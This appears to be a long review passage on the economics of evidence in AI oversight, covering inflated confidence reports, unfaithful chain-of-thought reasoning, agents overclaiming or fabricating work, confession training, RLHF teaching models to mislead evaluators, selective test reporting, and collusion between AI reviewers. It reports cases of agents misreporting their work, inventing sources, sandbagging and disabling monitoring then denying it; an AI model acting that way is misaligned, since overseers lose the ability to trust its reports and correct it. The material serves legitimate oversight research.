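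Once a model is trained, a penalty changes its behavior only if the model anticipates the penalty or the developer retrains the model. The company that built the model, however, responds to fines and lost customers. The economics of evidence therefore applies more directly to the evidence companies must give auditors than to the evidence models must give companies.

A second difficulty is that nobody knows a model's preferences, or whether it has any in the ordinary sense. Bergemann and colleagues say that a model's "preferences" can be shorthand for consistent choices, and acknowledge that those choices can depend on the prompt. But the audit rate needed to deter cheating depends on how strong the preferences are. If cheating were worth 100 to the agent instead of 1, deterring it with *P* = 9 and perfect detection would require auditing 92% of changes.

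The sandbagging result also assumes that the overseer knows how bias varies with ability. Suppose the company sets limits of $60 and $90 because it believes stronger agents are less biased, when they are actually more biased. The stronger agent passes the test honestly, gets the $90 limit and overpays by up to $40. The test measured ability correctly, but the company gave the most freedom to the agent that should have had the least. No capability test can reveal this mistake, so evidence about bias has to come from other sources, such as alignment audits or study of the model's internal workings.

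### Confidence reports that decide permissions

Many systems state how confident they are, and overseers can use that stated confidence to decide what a system may do alone. For example, an overseer might let a coding agent merge a change without review if the agent reports at least a 90% chance that the change is correct. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the agent also gains from approval.

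A developer can encourage accurate reports by using the *Brier score*, which penalises an agent by the square of the difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). On average, an agent does best by reporting its true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, claiming 90% adds an average penalty of 0.2² = 0.04. But if approval requires a claim of at least 90% and is worth more than 0.04 to the agent, the agent does best by claiming exactly 90%.

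Suppose an agent needs human approval for actions whose chance of success is below a threshold, and some of its most useful actions fall below it. Lovén and colleagues prove that the agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its exact chance of success and act without approval. It can do any two of these. A useful and honest agent has to ask for help on difficult tasks, a useful and independent one has to exaggerate its chance of success, and an honest and independent one has to choose safer, less useful actions.

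Exaggerated reports can still lead to the right decisions. Suppose the engineers want to approve every change with at least a 70% chance of being correct, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent. They can set the approval threshold at 90%. Agents with a true chance between 70% and 90% then claim 90% and get approval. Those below 70% would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval, so the engineers approve exactly the changes they wanted.

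This solution works only if the engineers know what approval is worth to the agent and that value is the same for every task. It also fails if approval is worth too much. At a value of 0.16, every agent with a true chance of at least 60% would be willing to claim 100%, so no threshold could exclude those between 60% and 70%.

Comparing reports with outcomes can expose exaggeration, but small exaggerations take a long time to find. Lovén and colleagues' bound implies that about 150 outcomes are enough to detect a 20-point exaggeration with a 5% risk each of a false positive and a false negative, while a 5-point exaggeration needs about 2,400.

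Lovén and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about how an agent's reports vary, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an accurate agent towards overstatement even if it does not plan to deceive. When those assumptions do not hold, the agent's reports can sometimes stay accurate throughout training.

The experiment is less informative than the theory. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and code, and its confidence was calculated from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. From up to 32 answers to each question, a program selected the one with the best combination of Brier score and a bonus for clearing a 70% confidence threshold. Without the bonus, choosing among 32 answers halved the average Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the penalty was 41% higher than without it. On difficult questions, about 66% of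 the selected answers had a confidence just above the threshold, compared with 19% without selection.

The same pattern appeared in two other model families. The selection program rewarded confidence above the threshold, though, so some exaggeration was almost guaranteed. The experiment confirms that this kind of selection pressure distorts confidence reports, but it does not measure how much a model trained under such a rule would exaggerate.

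One remedy is to require the agent to hand every task below the threshold to a trusted person or system, and to enforce that rule from outside the agent. Another is to have a separate critic report the confidence, and to reward the critic only for accuracy. Meta's automated reviewer, for example, already judges work that other agents wrote. Such a critic has no incentive to get the work approved, unless it learns to favour the agent it is judging.

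The critic must also know as much about the task as the agent does. Lovén and colleagues find that when the critic's estimates are slightly off, the share of unsuitable tasks it approves grows in proportion to the error, while the calibration penalty grows only with the square of the error. A critic with an excellent calibration score can therefore still approve a significant number of changes that should fall just below the approval threshold.

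## Fabricated and selective evidence

Besides exaggerating its confidence score, a system can mislead its overseer by reporting work it never did, or by showing one favourable result and leaving out nine others. How easily the overseer can be misled depends on what it can check for itself. The coding agent could support its refund change in three ways.

- *Checkable evidence.* The agent supplies a proof or a set of tests, and the engineers run the proof checker or the tests themselves. The agent can't fake a pass, though it may have chosen which tests to supply.
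- *Self-reports.* The agent states that it tested payments that time out, or explains why it edited an unrelated file. The engineers have only its word for this unless a separate record exists.
- *Persuasion.* The agent writes a fluent essay on why the new design could never pay a customer twice. The essay contains nothing that the engineers can run or look up, so it works only by convincing them.

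The same statement can move from one group to another. "All the tests pass" is a self-report until the engineers rerun the tests.

### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning is *faithful* if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a supposed expert's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

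The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and others, 2025), which Young (2026) summarises in *Lie to Me*. In their reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. The reasoning was therefore least informative about behaviour that training had rewarded, which an overseer would most want to find.

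Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Using a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the visible answers, so a user who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

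No single percentage describes a model, however. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a similar test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

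Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard test questions with nothing added and found that reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer with a different argument.

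The engineers may learn more from the refund agent's reasoning than these tests suggest. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, although a model sometimes keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Many models can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but few could plan a change across several hundred files that way.

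This advantage is shrinking as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models could do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could increase models' control over what their reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects the reasoning of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour.

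### Accounts of work that never happened

Claims about actions are easier to test than claims about reasoning, because an agent's commands leave a record. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models sets of files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. One of the five tasks was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Every set was small enough for each model to take in at once, and a file counted as read if the model had seen at least one line found only in that file.

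Even by that lenient standard, the agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

Some models made false statements, while others mostly left things out. In 61 incomplete reviews, Claude Opus 5 always mentioned its coverage, but 36 times it falsely claimed to have read everything. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but did not mention the gap in 54 others. An overseer who looked only for false statements would think Grok far more honest than it was. Asking for a list of the files read and comparing it with the record would expose both problems.

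Agents also misreport ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions with developers. In 37.24% of them, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. They also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted when users challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent said it had fixed missing database tables. It had changed the code, but its new routine skipped every instruction because each one began with a comment. The user discovered the failure only by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

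Other tests found much less misreporting. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small programming jobs with a tempting shortcut. Most never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), two coding agents ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the author could check. Agents may report short programming jobs more accurately because running the tests is part of the routine, whereas in a long review nothing draws attention to an unread file.

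Admissions seem to deserve more trust than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the records. Agents claimed completion in all nine reports that the records did not support, while none of the 21 reports admitting partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits an old assumption in the law of evidence that people rarely make false statements against their own interest.

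Companies have also disclosed cases of fabrication. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that invented earnings figures when it could not find the ones a user had asked for. Another model solved a problem by calculation but made up a source because its instructions required a citation. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that an agent removed a monitoring component from a program and then told the user it had not.

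Records kept outside the agent's control can expose such denials. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent also deceived the user to some degree, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the catalogue relies mainly on what companies chose to publish, and it omits cases that nobody noticed.

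Comparing reports with logs takes time, but a model can do much of it. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, picks out the checkable claims in a report and looks for supporting evidence in the agent's records. On 419 real reports, it scored 93.06 out of 100 on macro-F1, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The engineers could therefore check many of the refund agent's statements about what it did, but they have no comparable record of why it did it.

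### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

When no record can settle the question, a developer can try to make the model's own report more honest. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a *confession*, a separate report on its own answer.

1. The model answers a request and receives a reward for the answer on the usual grounds, such as correctness and style.
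2. A system message then asks for a confession. The model lists every instruction, stated or implied, that its answer should have followed.
3. For each instruction, the model reports whether the answer complied and why. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgment calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession only on how complete and accurate it is.
5. That score affects only the confession. The model keeps whatever reward it earned for the answer, even if it confesses to having cheated.

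The last step removes the usual reason to lie, since the model isn't penalized for an admission, but it doesn't explain why the model can't fool the second reward model too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, answer this with an example. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of getting a fake solution past the reward model, so cheating earns more reward. In the confession, a lie might also succeed 50% of the time, but honesty earns more as long as the reward model accepts an honest admission more often than that. It usually should, because the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the reward model only has to verify that.

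OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a judge that counted words badly. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became less accurate at spotting violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

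Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the chance that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all runs, not of violations. If the model broke instructions in 20% of runs, for example, it failed to confess to about 22% of its violations. A run with no confession would then have about a 5% chance of containing a violation, even if the model never confessed falsely. That is much lower than 20%, but still too high to justify merging a refund change without reading it.

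Most of the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model did not realise it had made. An agent that believes its refund code is correct has nothing to confess, so confessions can't replace a search for bugs. They are more useful for exposing deliberate shortcuts. If an agent admits that it skipped the timeout tests, for example, the engineers know to run them.

Later tests by Barak and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used a newer version of the training. After training, models that had misbehaved were more likely to say plainly that they had broken an instruction, and less likely to say only that they were unsure. Models that had behaved well mostly described their conduct correctly before and after training, so the reward did not produce many false confessions.

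On a sandbagging test, however, the confessions appeared to get worse. The model was told that the company would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold. The engineers would need to know that motive to predict what the agent will do next. In many tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, a monitoring model also did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the rules on its list without raising a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

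Confession training changes the same network that does the main task, so it could in theory make the model worse at that task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a separate set of weights that is switched off while the main model works. The paper also cites an experiment in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes went on to admit hidden objectives.

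The protection in step 5 also depends on how overseers use confessions. If the engineers rejected every change that came with a confession, and the company later trained the agent on which changes they accepted, the agent would again lose reward for confessing.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Persuasion becomes a problem when a system's reward depends on an overseer's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and the main model trains to score well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes outputs better or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They approximated human ratings of the programs by rewarding any that passed the two simplest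 tests. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, public ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's outputs were hardly more correct, but people approved more of them. The evaluators had not become careless, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. On the question task, the model had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments, selected quotations and invented statistics. A model rewarded for true correctness misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was the main cause.

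The programming result shows that evidence evaluators can check can also mislead them. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests. In one example, an untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the reference tests but failed the evaluator's first test, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the reference tests but all of the evaluator's. The passes were real, but the evaluator's tests were too simple to show whether the program worked.

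Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had identified deliberately planted deception almost perfectly. It did little better than guessing on their models, perhaps because the behaviour had emerged from ordinary training instead of being planted. Good results on planted faults may therefore be weak evidence that a detector will catch the persuasive errors that training produces by accident.

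Their models were tiny by current standards, and later experiments have mostly used AI judges instead of people, but the pattern has persisted. OpenAI's model with the false word counts learned to look compliant, and the generators that Google DeepMind trained without a critic learned to impersonate the judge. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate software environments, which raised its scores by adding assurances of success to predictions that were no more accurate. They also cite a test in which a fixed persuasive reply containing nothing about the task beat GPT-4's answers less than 1% of the time. So empty assurances don't fool every judge, and the greater danger is a persuasive answer that is also nearly right.

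### Choosing which test to show

A system can mislead without inventing anything if it chooses which results the overseer sees. Suppose the refund change has ten weak tests, and a flawed change passes each one 30% of the time, independently of the others. It fails all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so an agent that may choose which test to show has a genuine pass to show about 97% of the time. If the engineers name one test beforehand, the flawed change passes only 30% of the time.

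In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 changes are flawed. Suppose a good change passes each test 95% of the time, because tests sometimes fail for unrelated reasons.

| What the engineers require | Flawed changes that pass, on average | Good changes blocked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A pass on a test the agent picks | 19 of 20 | 0 of 980 |
| A pass on a test the engineers name beforehand | 6 of 20 | 49 of 980 |
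| All ten results, with at least eight passes | 0.03 of 20 | 11 of 980 |

Under the last rule, a flawed change passes eight or more tests about 0.16% of the time, so about one would get through in every 30 batches of 1,000 changes.

Seeing all ten results stops more flawed changes and blocks fewer good ones than naming one test does. A pass that the agent picked is nearly worthless as evidence, because the agent can find one for a flawed change almost as often as for a good one. These comparisons assume that the tests are independent. If the ten tests were minor variations that always passed or failed together, a flawed change would get through 30% of the time under each rule.

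Rerunning a test exposes an invented result but usually not a selected one, because a flawed change that passes the chosen test will normally pass it again. Reruns help against selection when the outcome varies from run to run, as it might if payments timed out at random. If the change passed only 30% of the time, an agent could run the test ten times and report only a passing run, but the engineers' own rerun would probably fail.

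The engineers should also choose the test after the agent has submitted its code and before anyone has seen a result. An agent that knows the test while writing its code can tailor the code to it, as Wen and colleagues' models did. The order is the same in the sum-check protocol, where the verifier picks its random number only after the prover has sent its line.

Full disclosure requires a trustworthy count of the tests. An agent that reports ten results may have run forty and left out the failures. The payment company's own test system should record every run, so the engineers don't have to ask the agent whether the list is complete.

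Critics who search for flaws can also select or fabricate evidence. A good change that passes each of the ten tests 95% of the time will fail at least one of them about 40% of the time, so a critic rewarded for finding faults could often report a failure and leave out the passes. It could also invent a fault, as proof graders and debate critics have done in training. The engineers can protect themselves in the same ways, by asking for an input that makes the code pay twice, running the code on that input themselves, and checking how many other inputs the critic tried.

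## Collusion between those who produce evidence and those who check it

Engineers who can't check everything themselves may use a second AI system or an outside auditor. *Collusion* is cooperation, deliberate or not, between parties whose opposition or independence the design relies on. Suppose the refund change pays some customers twice and a second model approves it. The model may have detected the fault and not reported it, which is deliberate collusion. Or it may have missed the fault because it was trained on much the same data as the coding agent and has the same blind spot. These cases need different remedies, because a reward for reporting faults may lead a checker to report those it detects, but won't reveal those it can't detect.

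### What has to be kept apart

A single prover facing a human verifier can try to deceive the person, but it has no second system to collude with. This advantage shrinks once the person hands the checking to another model. In the early prover-verifier games, a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover learned to accept every false claim.

Proofs with several provers, which Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced in 1988, require the verifier to keep the provers apart, much as police question suspects in separate rooms. Suppose two provers claim that some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula with 100 clauses, each containing three variables. The verifier picks a clause at random and asks the first prover for the values of its three variables. It then picks one of those variables, also at random, and asks the second prover for its value. It rejects the claim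 if the three values don't satisfy the clause or the provers disagree.

The second prover doesn't know which clause the first one received, so its answers amount to a fixed assignment. If the claim is false, that assignment fails at least one clause. When the verifier picks that clause, the first prover must either give values that fail it or change at least one value, and the verifier has at least a 1/3 chance of asking the second prover about a changed value. Each round exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/300, and 900 rounds expose it about 95% of the time. If the provers could talk between questions, the second could match the first every time, and running more rounds would not help.

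A prover could send the whole assignment for a formula this short. The method is useful when the assignment is too long to read, and later versions encode it so that a false claim fails in many places instead of one. The provers may plan their strategy together beforehand, so they can be copies of one model, as long as neither learns the other's question.

Besides isolation, debate requires an opponent that has an incentive to win and is able to find the fault. Flaw search requires a searcher with no stake in the result. A reviewing model that is rewarded when changes go through has a stake, as does a company that audits its own product.

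### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of flawed changes. If they err independently, only 1% get past both. But suppose 8% of flawed changes contain a fault that neither can see. Each reviewer then misses about 2% of the rest, and 8.04% get past both. In general, if a share β of flaws is invisible to all *k* reviewers and each independently misses a share *m* of the others, the share that nobody catches is

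β + (1 − β)*m*ᵏ.

Adding reviewers reduces only the second term. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) finds a similar ceiling when one model checks repeatedly or when all the checkers come from one model family. It recommends running two checks on the generating model's real mistakes. If both checks tend to miss the same mistakes, the money is better spent on a different model family, outside evidence or software tools than on more of the same checks.

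Measurements suggest that language models' errors overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same link between accuracy and overlap across 130 models, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. As models improve, people find their mistakes harder to spot and rely more on AI reviewers, while the reviewers' mistakes become more alike.

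Newer models still make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Part of that shortfall may come from giving weak models an equal vote, and an overseer may not know in advance which model is best.

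Some wrong options are tempting, so models could agree on them without having much else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by measuring how often other models chose the same option. It also estimated how different 38 models were by compressing pairs of their answers to unrelated open-ended questions, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. More similar pairs shared more failures on all ten tests, but the relationship was statistically clear on only four. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference to shared failure (0.141 and 0.139).

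A different kind of reviewer can roughly halve the overlap, but not remove it. A reviewer from another family doesn't always have to be stronger. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on a multiple-choice knowledge test, a model of the same size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger model. On open-ended trivia questions the stronger model did better, presumably because it knew more facts. Nearly all this evidence comes from questions with short answers, so it doesn't show how often two models would miss the same fault in 30,000 lines of code.

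### Judges that favour answers like their own

Shared mistakes also distort the scores that models give one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Leaving a model out of its own evaluation therefore isn't enough to remove this bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family.

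A judge that would have made the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark that mistake as correct, whoever wrote it. Hiding the author's name would not fix this, even though it looks like favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a related objection to studies in which judges prefer their own wrong answers. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to compare the solutions, and so choose its own by chance. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured whether the judge's vote changed.

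Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On a reading test, a small Llama model had given 33.5% of its vote to its own wrong answers, but it gave 7.6 points more to other models' wrong answers. On a set of open-ended requests, however, Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed an excess preference for their own inferior answers of 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points, while those with up to 3 billion showed none.

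A model can also rate its own work more leniently because of where that work appears in a conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and other actions, either in a new conversation where the action appeared as material from the user, or just after producing it. In the new conversation, models rated a working code patch above a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated the patch in the same reply that contained it, mainly because ratings of broken patches rose. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

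Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce it. The effect was strongest when the model reviewed work it had just produced and much weaker when it reviewed work by people or other models. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of examples could therefore overrate it. Khullar and colleagues doubt that this bias has the same cause as deliberate collusion, although the result is similar. The engineers can at least avoid the worst of the bias by running the review in a new conversation.

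### Debaters that share weights

In many debate experiments, one network argues both sides. The usual answer to worries about collusion is that the rewards are *constant-sum*, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, so no agreement between the debaters can increase both rewards.

When one network plays both generator and critic, it earns the same total reward however it plays. If each debate is worth one point, the two roles share that point whether the critic exposes a fault or says nothing. The network learns to win only if training compares each critique with alternative critiques of the same solution. Google DeepMind's experiment suggests that this can work, since its critic shared the generator's weights and still learned to attack almost everything.

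However, the debaters may care about more than the reward. Suppose the critic earns one point for exposing a fault, but both copies also value getting the code merged at two points each. If exposing the fault blocks the merge, the critic loses one point overall, so the debaters' preferences are not constant-sum even though their rewards are. A developer can raise the reward for winning until it outweighs the value the models place on other outcomes, but only if the developer has some idea how large that value is and the models still respond to the reward after training.

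A motive to win also doesn't give a critic knowledge it lacks. If the coding agent wrongly believes that the payment library rejects duplicate requests, a copy of it probably does too. The overlap is not total, since some critics that Elasky and colleagues tested helped the judge even though the same model had written the solution. But constant-sum rewards did not produce that benefit, because the models were not being trained.

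An honest debater that tries to win may also pursue another goal. Holland and colleagues point out that many different arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them for their effect on the judge's other beliefs, without making a false claim or changing the verdict. Rewarding wins doesn't prevent this, so a correct verdict is not evidence that the whole exchange was harmless. They suggest having the opponent look for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which narrows the debater's freedom but gives the verifier more work. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't show that current models behave this way.

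### Paying a supervisor to stay silent

The standard economic model of deliberate collusion comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, journal version 1986). In it, an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker, and the supervisor may find evidence that the worker would like to hide. The supervisor can conceal evidence but can't forge it.

Suppose a worker's job may be easy or hard, and the owner pays the worker $100 extra unless the supervisor proves that the job is easy. A worker with an easy job would pay the supervisor up to $100 to hide the proof. To prevent this, the owner has to offer the supervisor a reward for the proof that is at least what the bribe is worth to the supervisor. If the bribe is worth the full $100, the reward must be $100 and the owner saves nothing overall. If the need for secrecy makes the $100 bribe worth only $60 to the supervisor, a $60 reward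 is enough and the owner saves $40.

The owner can also reduce the extra pay so that the worker has less to hide, though less may then get done when the job really is difficult. It can also recover the rewards by cutting the supervisor's fixed salary, if the supervisor will accept a less certain income. The cost of collusion therefore depends on the setting. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that collusion adds no cost when the supervisor monitors a worker's effort and reports "hard" information.

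If the supervisor can invent evidence as well as hide it, the worker may have to pay to avoid a false accusation, and in the extreme case the reports are useless to the owner. Requiring checkable evidence stops a critic from inventing faults but not from hiding faults it has found. To prevent that, the engineers would have to reward the critic more for reporting a real fault than it could gain by staying silent.

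### Rewards that make AI systems check one another

Bergemann and colleagues examine whether an overseer can use several AI systems to discipline one another. In *peer scoring*, an agent's reward depends on how well its report predicts another agent's report. Their numerical example can be recast as a code review in which two reviewers examine a change that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If it is sound, neither reviewer finds a problem. If it is flawed, exactly one of them sees the flaw, with equal chances for each. The engineers merge the change only if both reviewers report that it is clean, and each reviewer gains one point from a merge. The scores below are nine times those in the original example.

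| Reviewer's report | Score if the other reports "clean" | Score if the other reports "flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean" | 7 | 1 |
| "Flaw" | 9 | −9 |

A reviewer that sees the flaw knows that the other saw nothing and will report "clean". Telling the truth earns it 9 points, and lying earns 7 plus 1 for the merge. A reviewer that finds nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other also found nothing. Reporting "clean" then earns about 5.7 points on average, including the possible point for a merge, and reporting "flaw" earns 3. Each reviewer does best by telling the truth if the other does, and the engineers never need to know whether the change is flawed.

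The guarantee covers only a reviewer who lies alone. If both always report "clean", each earns 8 points, while honesty earns an average of 6.5. Either could then gain a point by breaking the agreement and reporting "flaw", so two strangers might not keep to it, but two copies of one model might if they expect each other to behave alike.

Peer scoring also requires the designer to know what each type of agent believes about the others, and those beliefs must differ between types. The designer must be able to make the rewards as large as necessary. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Qiu and others that used a related method, in which an expert model supplied the predictions. The method recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when they were trained to deceive.

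*Coupled rewards* use the disagreement between two agents to work out how biased each one is. Suppose the right refund is $50. One agent prefers to pay $10 too much and the other $4 too little, so they would choose $60 and $46. Penalising disagreement alone would push both towards the midpoint, $53, which is still wrong. But if the overseer knows how the two biases are related, it can work out both from the gap between the payments and set rewards that correct for them. In one version, the agents end up paying $50.70 and $49.30, and the overseer can make the remaining error as small as it likes.

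The proof assumes that the biases point in opposite directions and follow a known relationship, and that both agents know the right amount. Copies of one model would probably violate the first condition. If both preferred to overpay by $10, they would agree on $60, and under the scheme, their agreement would count as a sign that neither was biased. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design the rewards when the biases have no known relationship.

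In their third application, a weak monitor regulates a stronger agent. The monitor can see the agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but not the right refund, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The monitor is also biased toward refunds $10 above the right amount. Their formulas give these typical errors (root mean square).

| What the monitor may do | Agent is unbiased | Agent overpays by $30 |
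|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or impose a fixed $50 refund | $0 | $30 |
| Set an upper or lower limit on refunds | $5 | $25 |
| Choose the agent's rewards | $10 | $10 |

With full control over the rewards, the monitor makes the agent share the monitor's $10 bias, which helps if the agent was more biased than that and does harm if the agent was unbiased. To minimise the average squared error, the company should give the monitor full control when the chance of a biased agent is above about 12%, let it set limits when the chance is between about 9% and 12%, and let it only approve or reject when the chance is below about 9%. An unbiased monitor would reject the agent that overpays by $30, but this monitor approves that agent because it shares part of the agent's bias.

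The company can do better by restricting the rewards the monitor can choose from. The monitor reports the agent's bias, and the company sets rewards that cancel exactly that amount. If the monitor reports $20 instead of $30 to keep a $10 overpayment, the agent has an incentive to make an absurdly large payment whenever the right refund is above $90. The monitor would lose more from those payments than it would gain from the $10 overpayments, so it reports truthfully and the agent pays the right amount.

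For this to work, the company must know an upper limit on the monitor's bias and be willing to allow the absurd payments. The monitor must know the agent's bias exactly. The monitor and the agent must not make a side deal, because an agent that promised never to make an absurd payment would remove the monitor's reason to be truthful. These results are mathematical, and Bergemann and colleagues did not test them on AI systems.

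### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Experiments have produced strong evidence about human auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily had to be audited every year by an auditor they chose and paid. Auditors who filed false reports risked losing their licences, but competition rewarded leniency. Factories paid 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues.

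In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, randomly placing about half of 473 plants under new rules.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
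- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these *back-checks* earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

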